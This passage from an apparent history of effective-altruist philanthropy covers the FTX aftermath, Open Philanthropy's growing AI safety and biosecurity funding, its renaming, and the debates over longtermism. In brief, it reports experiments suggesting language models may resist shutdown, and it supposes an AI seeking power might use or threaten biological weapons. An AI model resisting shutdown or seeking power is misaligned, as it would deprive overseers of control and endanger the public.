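Much of the criticism of the movement's leaders concerns warnings they may have ignored. In 2018 many of Alameda's early staff, some of them effective altruists, left together after falling out with Bankman-Fried. Kerry Vaughan, who knew several of them, wrote that they had complained of extreme risks, large losses and poor controls on the movement of money. One of those who left thought parts of Vaughan's account were inaccurate, but agreed that Bankman-Fried had an enormous appetite for risk.

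Only some people heard the warnings. A commenter from Lightcone wrote that almost every leader of the movement he talked to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people, though nobody he spoke to expected a huge fraud. Someone else who asked leaders in 2021 heard only that the split had been bitter. People who passed on warnings often asked for secrecy because they feared retaliation, so many of those praising Bankman-Fried in public never learned of his reputation.

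Lightcone took the fund's money anyway. The commenter said he would rather accept grants from someone he distrusted than use up money from funders with better values. This makes sense if only the donor bears the cost, but not if the money turns out to belong to someone else. Each respected grantee also makes the donor look more trustworthy.

### Investigations and the end of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Beckstead and MacAskill had been trustees while they worked for the Future Fund, which committed about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Effective Ventures project. They had to step back from decisions about FTX after the collapse, and both left the board in 2023. Howie Lempel, formerly of Open Philanthropy, became interim chief executive of Effective Ventures' British charity.

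MacAskill said little in public for more than a year. He had a blog post ready by March 2023, but Mintz told him that publishing it might influence other witnesses, and he recalled that the firm would have considered resigning if he went ahead. His own lawyers also advised silence. That was probably in his interest, but his silence left members of the movement guessing what its most prominent advocate had known.

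Effective Ventures reported in December 2023 that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the organisation knew about the fraud, but it did not publish the full report. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, found in its own inquiry that the trustees had acted quickly after the collapse to protect the charity's money. Neither finding settles whether leaders should have taken the 2018 warnings more seriously.

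Effective Ventures also announced that its projects would become independent and that it would then close. Operating under Effective Ventures had saved the projects the cost of separate accountants and lawyers, but it meant that FTX's claims against one project threatened all the others' money. Giving What We Can, which runs the charitable pledge, left in 2024 and 80,000 Hours left in 2025, and each now has its own trustees.

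80,000 Hours had already rewritten parts of its advice. The organisation thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's embrace of "naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. It added him to its article on earning to give as a negative example, put more weight on character and avoiding harm, and began to talk about doing "more good" instead of "the most good". It also started vetting the people it featured and stopped listing founding new projects as a priority path, partly because less money was available for them.

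Separate boards reduce conflicts of interest but don't bring in independent donors. A commenter on MacAskill's post observed that most large charities have to satisfy many donors, some of whom will demand answers after a scandal, whereas Effective Ventures had only one donor it needed to keep. That donor was Open Philanthropy, and FTX's collapse made the movement more dependent on it.

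## 2022–2025: AI safety funding after ChatGPT and the retreat from the word "longtermism"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. AI safety had lost one of its main funders just before public interest in AI grew enormously. Open Philanthropy was poorly placed to replace the lost funding. The money available to it had roughly halved during 2022, largely because Moskovitz's shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had lost value. It nevertheless put more money into AI safety over the next three years, and it stopped calling that work longtermist.

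### A larger share for catastrophic risks

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy staff began to work out how much of Moskovitz and Tuna's money should go to global health and wellbeing and how much to AI and biosecurity. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reported that, as a result, Open Philanthropy would try to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants. It would also cut its donations to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year, their 2020 level.

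One reason was the loss of FTX's money. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, so after the collapse it expected the field to receive less than half as much in total. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns to spending are logarithmic, which means that halving the expected total doubles the value of an extra dollar.

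Berger admitted that the forecast had been very wrong. Most of the billions that Open Philanthropy later removed from its calculation had never existed, so it had underrated the grants for as long as it believed Bankman-Fried's fortune was real. The grants had not become twice as good since 2020.

Another reason was that health grants tend to be about equally cost-effective, while grants on catastrophic risks vary a great deal. Suppose ten health grants all score between 10 and 12, and ten grants on catastrophic risks are spread evenly from 1 to 100. If money runs short and the funding bar rises from 10 to 13, all the health grants lose funding, but only one of the others does. A fall in assets should therefore reduce health spending more. But nobody can measure the highest scores among the catastrophic-risk grants, and one would also expect a wide spread if staff were guessing.

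Governments were also setting up AI safety institutes and legislators were drafting bills, so grantees had more chance to influence policy. The press now covered AI constantly, but other philanthropists still gave little. Berger, who in 2014 had been inclined to side with researchers who dismissed the danger, now expected AI to transform more of society. Tuna moved in the same direction. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she recalled that her heart had been in global health and that she had not shared her colleagues' urgency about AI. She said she changed her mind because she had watched the evidence of progress accumulate and trusted the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument.

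Neither of them reported caring more about future generations than before. Longtermism had helped put AI on Open Philanthropy's list of causes, but a decade later the reasons for expanding the programme were mostly about the technology and who else was funding the work.

Much of the growth in funding came before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's grants on catastrophic risks increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them only doubled. In 2023, Open Philanthropy lifted its pause on new commitments and hired people, but its grants in these areas hardly rose.

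### "Too slow"

Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that it committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. 80,000 Hours counted $9 million in spending across the whole field in 2017. The $50 million excludes grants for AI policy and for training people, so Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety in 2024 was higher.

Its technical team spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. The US and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic soon used some of these tests to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or creating a pandemic.

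Berger thought $50 million had been too little. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants. It had also been slow to notice that better AI systems made safety research more productive. Researchers in 2016 had to reason about how a powerful system might resist being switched off, but by 2024 they could test language models for this behaviour, and a few experiments had produced suggestive evidence of it.

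Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy published a request for proposals in technical AI safety, listing the research directions it found most promising. It planned to spend at least $40 million within a few months, almost as much as in all of 2024. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, had decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI progress. Peter Favaloro took over from her late that year, after a search for an experienced outsider failed. Berger was also asking whether Good Ventures should spend much faster, in case transformative AI was close. The answer depended partly on whether anyone could find enough good projects.

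Policy work went less well that year. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks before releasing a system, and a well-organised lobby against safety regulation appeared. Berger had not expected such a strong reaction and wondered whether safety advocates had partly provoked it by going too far.

Some journalists thought Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate. Berger replied that its grantees disagreed profoundly with one another. Some grantees had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while a RAND study reported that current models did not add to the risk. This disagreement is better evidence of the grantees' independence than the variety of safety methods Open Philanthropy had funded earlier, because the RAND result weakened the case for alarm. It does not show that people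 who reject the concern entirely had much chance of a grant.

### New names

Open Philanthropy changed the names of its programmes over the same period.

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Longtermism (the whole portfolio) | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| By March 2024 | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI |
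| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |

Open Philanthropy explained in a footnote that it made the first change because AI and biological risks were not only long-term problems, since either could threaten many lives in the near future. According to *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program*, it made the third change because some people thought it opposed AI or technology in general. The vast majority of the programme's grants still went to preventing catastrophes.

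The new label probably also appealed more to the public. In 2022, MacAskill described message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which the public responded better to "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" than to "existential risk". Another problem after November 2022 was that many people had first heard of longtermism through Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy did not give that association as a reason for the change, but it was openly uneasy about its own association with effective altruism.

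Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, made that worse. Open Philanthropy had paid for Effective Ventures to buy it as a venue for workshops and conferences when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. People mocked it as the effective altruists' castle. By early 2024 Open Philanthropy had asked Effective Ventures to sell it. Berger regretted not objecting to the purchase when he was co-chief executive, because it had embarrassed many people who had nothing to do with it. He did not mind that the grant fell below the new, higher bar, since a bold funder will make some grants like that. He also wanted Open Philanthropy to have "a little more independence" from a community and brand it could not control.

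### Counting only people alive today

Some effective altruists had argued for leaving longtermism out of their pitches even before FTX collapsed. In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, Neel Nanda (2022), an AI safety researcher who had just joined Anthropic, argued that two claims were enough to justify working on AI and biological risks: that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1 percent chance. He cared more about people alive now than about distant generations and did not really consider himself a longtermist, but he thought this made almost no difference to what he should do.

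Two months later, the popular blogger Scott Alexander made the same case more bluntly in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022). He cited a forecast by Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. He argued that anyone under about 50 might therefore die from it, along with everyone they knew, so it seemed perverse to start by asking them to care about the year 30,000.

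A large risk is not enough to justify a grant, as one commenter pointed out to Nanda. There also has to be a good plan for reducing it, and many people in both fields thought that careless work could make things worse. So suppose that the risk from AI is 1 percent and that $1 billion of safety work removes a hundredth of it. The risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, and with eight billion people alive:

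*0.01% × 8 billion = 800,000 expected lives saved*

*$1 billion ÷ 800,000 = $1,250 per life*

If a good health charity can save a life for $5,000, the AI work is four times as cost-effective, even counting only people alive today. It would still match the charity if $1 billion cut the risk by only 0.0025 percentage points.

Karnofsky had reached a similar position. He had very mixed feelings about whether creating an extra good life is as valuable as preventing a death, but he wrote in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* that the largest risks deserved attention even under much lower estimates of how many people they affect.

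Shulman and Thornley apply the argument to governments. They object that the usual longtermist argument "overshoots". If the whole future is at stake, a government should impose extreme costs on its own citizens for a tiny reduction in risk, which no democracy could accept as a basis for policy. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids this conclusion and, they argue, still implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They would also let governments count what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. Toby Ord disagreed with the overshoot objection. He thought the permanent end of humanity would be especially bad, and worth great effort to avoid, on many moral views, not only longtermist ones.

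Cost-benefit analysis is so favourable because governments value a life much more highly than charities do. US agencies typically value preventing one American death at $10 million or more. At $10 million per death, $1 billion of spending breaks even if it saves 100 of about 330 million Americans. The table compares the break-even points.

| Whose lives count | Price of a life | Cut in risk at which $1 billion breaks even |
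|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people alive today | $5,000 | 0.0025 points |
| 330 million Americans | $10 million | 0.00003 points |
| 10¹⁴ future people | $5,000 | 0.0000002 points |

A donor can't justify a grant by what a government would pay to save a life, because spending $10 million to save one is a poor use of charitable money while bednets can do it for about $5,000. But the second row gives a donor who counts only present people a good reason to fund policy work. If advocates can persuade a government to buy protection that its citizens would consider a bargain, a small grant may direct a much larger amount of public money.

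### Where longtermism still changes the answer

Alexander knew that longtermists and other people could disagree in principle. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people who count only present lives, but a longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war. He doubted that anyone faces such choices. A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction saves about 7,000 present lives, and saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost about $30 million. He expected that a donor with $30 million could reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

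Open Philanthropy's figures cast doubt on this. Its 2021 estimate for the last dollar of its longtermist spending implies a cost of $200 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, nearly seven times Alexander's figure. At that cost, saving people alive today would not be enough to justify a grant, although Open Philanthropy expected AI safety grants to be more cost-effective.

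The answer also depends on how much other people have already spent. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) tested Alexander's and Nanda's claims and concluded that putting extinction ahead of near-term charity might require some concern for later generations. A commenter on the post guessed that after the first $1 billion, further money might achieve 10 to 100 times less. In the example above, the cost of saving a life would then rise from $1,250 to between $12,500 and $125,000, and bednets would be the better choice for the donor. The present-lives argument therefore becomes weaker as the field receives more funding.

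Longtermism also affects which catastrophes matter most. Parfit saw a large gap between a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. If only present people count, the difference is just the last 1 percent of deaths. By that standard, a refuge where a few thousand people could survive and rebuild would be worth almost nothing, but for a longtermist it might be one of the best things to fund. Nanda accepted this. He thought the collapse of civilisation would be bad enough to spend his life preventing, whether or not anyone survived.

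The two views differ most over whether to slow AI down. In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill worried that people who care only about the present generation might want to speed AI up if they learned how much it could do for them. About 60 million people die each year. If safe and highly advanced AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. For someone who counts only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If 10¹⁴ future lives also count, a reduction of 0.00006 percentage points would be enough.

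MacAskill gave other reasons for keeping the word. Humanity might control AI but use it to lock in bad values permanently, which would be a disaster for the future even if nobody died. If AI progress slowed, people recruited through fear for their own lives might lose interest, whereas longtermists would look for the next threat. He promoted longtermism rather than strong longtermism, partly because he thought the two usually recommended the same actions.

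Open Philanthropy kept a separate funding bar for the renamed portfolio, so its AI safety grants still did not have to do more good per dollar for people alive today than malaria bednets. Some of them probably would have. But a funder that defends its grants by pointing to people alive today could reasonably be asked to show the comparison.

### Departures in 2024

Karnofsky, who had invented much of this system, took a leave of absence to work on AI and formally stepped down as Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive in July 2023 (Berger, 2024, *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*). He stayed on as director of AI strategy until 29 April 2024, when he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to study which AI capabilities might lead to a catastrophe and how to detect them early. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*,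 Berger (2024) credited him with leading Open Philanthropy to put substantially more weight on catastrophic risks than it had at first.

Howie Lempel returned to manage the catastrophic risk programmes for a time. Emily Oehlsen, who had led global health and wellbeing, then took over biosecurity in mid-2024 and AI in 2025, when she became president. By then, the 2021 division between two chief executives had ended.

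Two weeks before Karnofsky left, Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in 2005. Much of the vocabulary of existential risk came from the institute. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. In a final report quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, institute researcher Anders Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation" by the faculty.

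The university called the closure a difficult decision and praised the institute's contribution, but said little about its reasons. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes a passage that compares the institute to a fish that grew too big for its hole in the reef, and says that a growing organisation has to manage its relations with its neighbours. The freeze began two years before FTX failed, so the dates don't support reading the closure as part of the later reaction against longtermism. By the time the institute closed, its subject no longer depended on one department, because AI companies, governments and nonprofits were all studying questions it had helped to make respectable.

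On 14 June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced that the foundation would leave several small areas and would not, by default, enter new ones in the near term. The areas it was leaving accounted for less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one programme. Good Ventures said that it had expanded too fast, that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, and that they wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they felt committed to. It stressed that the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and conceded that it was probably giving up some significant opportunities.

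The cuts affected work on both present and future concerns. According to a comment in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, Good Ventures cut funding for work on wild animals and on farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, and that funding had paid for much of Rethink Priorities' recent research. Another funder committed to supporting the insect work through the end of 2026. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider such grants again.

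Moskovitz added in an online discussion that every cause took some of his energy as well as money, and that the energy was harder to justify where he lacked conviction. He had thought for a long time about helping insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs, and was not yet persuaded. Karnofsky's worldview buckets had not allowed for this limit. They rested on the assumption that a funder could back ideas it found merely plausible, but someone still has to answer for each grant in public, and diversification does not make that easier.

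Berger concluded that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. After FTX collapsed, there had been little alternative.

### Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy had always planned to advise other donors. It began doing so in earnest in 2024, when those donors supplied about 15 percent of the funds it raised or directed. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving to mark the change. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 across all causes, mostly from Good Ventures. Other donors had provided over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025 before the name change was announced.

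This reduced AI safety's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna less than the totals suggest, because the two large joint funds Coefficient Giving had launched by then were for other causes. One put $125 million towards reducing lead poisoning, and the other put $120 million towards promoting economic growth and scientific progress. Donors who wanted help with catastrophic risks could also turn to Longview Philanthropy, which specialises in advising wealthy people on them. Longview can raise money from other donors, which protects grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna lose interest. But Coefficient Giving helped pay for Longview's early operations, and Longview is less likely to bring in a different view of what to fund.

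Coefficient Giving says in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that the name better reflects its work with many donors. It also had a more practical reason for the change, because some journalists had thought that Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, and some applicants had confused it with George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

Each programme became a fund that outside donors could contribute to. The AI programme is now the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The team formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" now makes its grants through that fund and a new Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which supports work on several risks at once. In 2018 Karnofsky had hoped to set the split between causes by careful reasoning about worldviews. The split now depends partly on which funds donors choose, so it may differ from what Coefficient Giving's staff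 think best. They have said they are comfortable with that.

In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, the organisation answered "Nope" to the question of whether its relationship with effective altruism had changed. It said it still shared many goals with effective altruists and would keep funding the Centre for Effective Altruism. Tuna told Forbes India that she preferred to emphasise the movement's ideas "over the label". The funds' names no longer included the word "longtermism", but the team that once had it in its name had the same members and was doing the same work.

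## 2021–2026: Biosecurity grants after COVID-19

Open Philanthropy's early biosecurity grants went mainly to policy centres, and COVID-19 had shown how easily governments could fail to use good advice. Over the next few years, Open Philanthropy's staff became more interested in equipment that would protect people from any pathogen, including previously unknown ones. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who joined from the Future of Humanity Institute in 2019 and came to run the biosecurity programme, first described this strategy publicly in 2025, in an interview with 80,000 Hours and a post called *The Four Pillars*.

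The policy grants continued, and in January 2025 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense received $4.6 million, according to Longterm Wiki, more than its two grants of early 2020 combined. Snyder-Beattie also said that most of his budget still went to preventing attacks and accidents. He saw the defences as a backup, but thought they could absorb far more money and might attract other donors.

### Why start with the lungs

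Snyder-Beattie thinks that listing the dangerous pathogens and developing a vaccine or drug for each works for natural outbreaks but not against a determined attacker, who can choose something that isn't on the list. The attacker also spends less. The United States paid over $1 billion for enough smallpox vaccine to cover its population, and he estimates that an attack might cost a thousandth as much.

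In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, he instead asks what an attack would have to damage to threaten humanity's survival. He puts less than 1 percent of the risk on attacks that make the planet uninhabitable, since the oxygen in the air would last over 1,000 years even if all photosynthesis stopped. He puts less than 5 percent on attacks on crops, partly because a colleague, Adin Richards, found that industry could make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive. He puts the rest, over 95 percent, on pathogens that infect people.

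These pathogens have to enter the body, so a good physical barrier should work even against one that nobody predicted. The lungs are the hardest route to block, because people can sterilise water and surfaces but have to keep breathing.

The percentages are Snyder-Beattie's own judgments, and they apply to humanity's survival. If factories could feed only hundreds of millions, most of the eight billion people alive today would starve. Someone who cares mainly about present people should worry much more about crops than he does.

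His four pillars are protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medicines that scientists develop once they have identified the threat. The first three are meant to protect people until the fourth is ready. COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and even the 100 days that vaccine developers now aim for might be too long. By his figures, the Omicron variant infected about 80 percent of China's population in six weeks. He thought the first three pillars could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

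### Masks for the people who keep the power on

Snyder-Beattie's preferred mask is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. A good one removes 99 percent of the particles in the air. If it also filters the wearer's breath, and two people who meet are both wearing one, the share of particles that passes between them is:

*1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000*

He thinks this would probably stop even measles. Such a mask usually costs less than $50, its filters last six months, and it can be stored for at least ten years, perhaps 20. He is reasonably confident the price could fall to $10.

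Disposable masks run out much faster. In 2022 the US national stockpile held about 540 million of them for roughly 50 million essential workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. That was about ten days' supply at one mask per worker per day. Snyder-Beattie proposed storing 30 million reusable respirators, for less than $500 million, to protect the workers who run power plants, water systems and hospitals. His team has funded ProEquip, which works on such stockpiles. A US government agency paid for research behind the respirator he showed in the interview, but the only large government order he knew of came from the Department of Defense.

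The case for a donor buying the masks depends on the risk of a pandemic worse than COVID-19. A good health charity can save a life for $5,000, so a $500 million stockpile would have to save 100,000 lives to match it. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate of a 50 percent chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years, which implies about 43 percent over the 20 years that the masks might last. If such a pandemic killed 800,000 Americans, as COVID-19 did by the end of 2021, the expected loss would be about 340,000 lives. The stockpile would have to prevent about 30 percent of those deaths, which seems too much to expect from masks for a tenth of the population. A government that values each life at $10 million, however, could justify the stockpile if it saved only 50 people.

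The plan also depends on people wearing the masks. Snyder-Beattie said that $50 million could mean "no more pandemics in Norway", but that sum would only buy a $10 mask for almost every Norwegian. He reasonably expects people to be far more careful when infection means almost certain death. But the masks collect condensation, muffle speech and fit badly over beards, and he had not yet worn one for a full working week. He named human error as one of the plan's main weaknesses.

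### Cleaner indoor air

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. In most pandemics they could do so safely by keeping away from anyone infected, but if a pathogen persisted in soil or dust, they would need clean buildings.

Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, cleans the air by killing germs. It penetrates skin and eyes much less than ordinary germicidal ultraviolet, so lamps could run while people are in the room. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for projects on far-UVC, outbreak monitoring and protective equipment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Convergent Research*. Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity* puts Open Philanthropy's support for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit founded in 2023, at about $1.85 million. The nonprofit has published a 266-page review of far-UVC.

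Eadie and colleagues reported in 2022 that far-UVC lamps in a room-sized laboratory chamber cut the level of an airborne bacterium by about 98 percent. Showing that the lamps prevent infections in a school or office is much harder, because people can also be infected elsewhere. The lamps are still scarce and expensive, and Snyder-Beattie did not think they could be everywhere within two years.

He was more hopeful about glycol vapours, which theatres use in fog machines and industry already makes in bulk. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that they cut airborne germs by a factor of up to 10,000. In a real building, where air moves in and out, he expected a factor of about 30. People might also turn household fans and insulation into emergency air filters. He thought $5–10 million a year would pay for a team to test these ideas and write a guide, but he knew of nobody working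 on improvised filters full-time.

### Searching sewage for unknown diseases

Open Philanthropy has funded the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio that uses metagenomic sequencing on wastewater from more than 20 sites across the United States. Doctors usually test for diseases they already suspect, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The project has also tried swabbing people in the Boston subway.

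The method is most useful for infections that spread long before they cause symptoms, as HIV did for decades. The observatory found that influenza C, which doctors rarely test for, was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city. Sequencing can evidently find infections that ordinary testing misses, but it has not yet given the first warning of a dangerous new epidemic.

In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected the observatory to be able to detect a new pathogen by the end of the year before it had infected 1 percent of a population. His goal was 0.1 percent. If infections double every three days, half the population will have caught the disease nine doublings after that point:

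*0.1% × 2⁹ ≈ 51%, after 27 days*

Detection at 1 percent leaves about 17 days. The improvement therefore gains ten days but requires roughly ten times as much sequencing. If infections doubled once a month, the same extra sequencing would gain over three months. Snyder-Beattie did not expect sequencing to contain an outbreak by itself.

By 2026 his team had moved sequencing and far-UVC outside its core priorities. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) said the funder was much less likely to support them than protective equipment, air filters or disinfectant vapours. The change fits Snyder-Beattie's preference for measures that could be ready in two or three years. It may leave slower technologies underfunded if the danger takes longer to arrive.

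### Checking who orders DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Zabel had worried that companies would drop these checks as DNA got cheaper.

Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Interventions* describes two providers of tools that reduce the cost of screening. SecureDNA, whose founders include the biologist Kevin Esvelt and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, screens orders for free. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which began inside NTI and became an independent Swiss foundation in February 2024, develops open-source screening software. Open Philanthropy had funded NTI's biosecurity work since 2017, so one of its early policy grantees helped create a practical safeguard.

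Companies can choose not to screen their customers even when screening software is free. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was still looking for people to campaign for enforceable screening laws in the United States and the European Union. It was also still looking for ways to fix weaknesses in existing systems.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life uses the same form of DNA and the same form of protein. Some scientists hoped to build a bacterium out of the opposite forms, and the US National Science Foundation had given about $4 million for research towards one.

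In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they would be safe. The scientists feared that the immune systems of people, animals and many plants would fail to recognise the bacteria, and that the bacteria could spread through the environment. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell herself. Snyder-Beattie says that most of the scientists who once wanted to build mirror bacteria now lead the effort to prevent their creation.

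Snyder-Beattie gives those scientists most of the credit. His team has funded the work that followed, including the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works with leading scientists around the world to coordinate a response. Donors could help at this stage because no company was selling mirror organisms and few careers depended on them. The scientists also handled the information hazard sensibly. They decided together what to publish, and Snyder-Beattie thought that making such an organism was still far beyond the ability of any terrorist group.

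Scientists disagree more about which research should stop than about the mirror organism itself. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, has argued that this work should continue and that a whole mirror organism is a long way off. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce and might make useful drugs. Snyder-Beattie agrees that most of them are harmless, but he worries that permitted research could gradually make the last step to a whole organism easy.

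The danger is also uncertain. He thought the chance that a release would be catastrophic was probably above 10 percent but not necessarily above 80. He had once put the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 to 2 percent, and guessed that the scientists' agreement had cut it by a factor of two to four. The remaining risk would then be 0.25 to 1 percent, although he mentioned only the lower figure. If he is even roughly right, the warning was one of the most valuable results of biosecurity work. But these are guesses about an organism that doesn't exist, and nobody can check how many people would have tried to make it.

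### How AI changed the argument

Zabel had compared AI and biological risks as separate problems, but by 2025 Snyder-Beattie thought they were connected. AI might give a small group the expertise that once required a large state programme. An AI system trying to seize power might also use a biological weapon, or threaten to, since disease could not harm it.

He came to believe that most existential risk from biology was indirect, and that direct extinction was less likely than he had once thought. A pandemic might, for example, leave too few people to rebuild industry, or form part of an AI takeover. His estimate of biological risk therefore depends partly on his view of AI, and someone who thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched should put the risk lower.

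AI had also shaped Snyder-Beattie's idea of a solution. In 2020 Carl Shulman suggested that a world made rich by AGI could quickly build whole cities as secure as the safest laboratories. Snyder-Beattie had assumed that protection against a threat like mirror bacteria would have to wait for that wealth. After his team did the calculations, he concluded that existing respirators and air filters might be enough.

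There is little experimental evidence on whether AI helps attackers. In February 2026 Hong and co-authors published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 who could use language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent).

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because with so few successes a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate more than half the time. Developers have since released much stronger models, and beginners may be the wrong people to test. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* reports Richard Moulange's view that AI most helps people who are already skilled but still have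 room to improve. In 2026 Coefficient Giving asked for studies of whether AI could help experts.

That June, Anthropic published a more worrying assessment. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A company that wants to sell a model has reason to play down the danger, so the admission deserves some weight. The assessment is consistent with the trial, which tested older models on people with far less skill, but neither result shows how much more likely an attack has become.

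Coefficient Giving decided not to wait for better evidence, and said in an April 2026 call for proposals that its biosecurity team wanted to spend more, and faster, partly because of AI (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Spending without that evidence is easier to defend for respirators than for measures aimed only at AI misuse, because respirators would also help in a natural pandemic or after a laboratory accident.

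### A sixth of AI's budget

Biosecurity grants grew quickly but stayed far smaller than AI grants. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
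| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the year | Over $150 million so far | Not yet comparable |

Other donors probably widen the gap between AI safety and biosecurity funding. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists several more funders, including Longview, which directed over $60 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to give $20–40 million in 2026. Biosecurity had also lost Bankman-Fried's foundation, which at first gave more to biosecurity than to AI.

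The difference in staff is at least as large. Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for the worst biological disasters. MATS, a single training programme for AI safety researchers, takes several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Much of the gap follows from what these funders believe about the risks. If returns to spending are logarithmic, as Open Philanthropy has assumed, and the two problems are equally tractable, a donor should divide money in proportion to the size of each risk. Under Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, biosecurity would get 25 percent of the money. Snyder-Beattie compared a 30 percent risk from AI with a 1 to 3 percent risk from biology, which would reduce biosecurity's share to between 3 and 9 percent. Its actual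 share is between these two results. Snyder-Beattie thinks biosecurity is unusually tractable and neglected, which would justify giving it more than its share of the risk.

Biosecurity also has fewer projects ready for large grants. Snyder-Beattie said that very few of his team's grants came from waiting for applications. Staff usually had to learn a subject, do the first 5 percent of a project themselves, and then find someone to lead it. Years of discretion about the field's plans probably made it harder to recruit people. AI safety now has organisations that can use very large grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one of them, Resolution, about as much as it had given to all of biosecurity so far that year.

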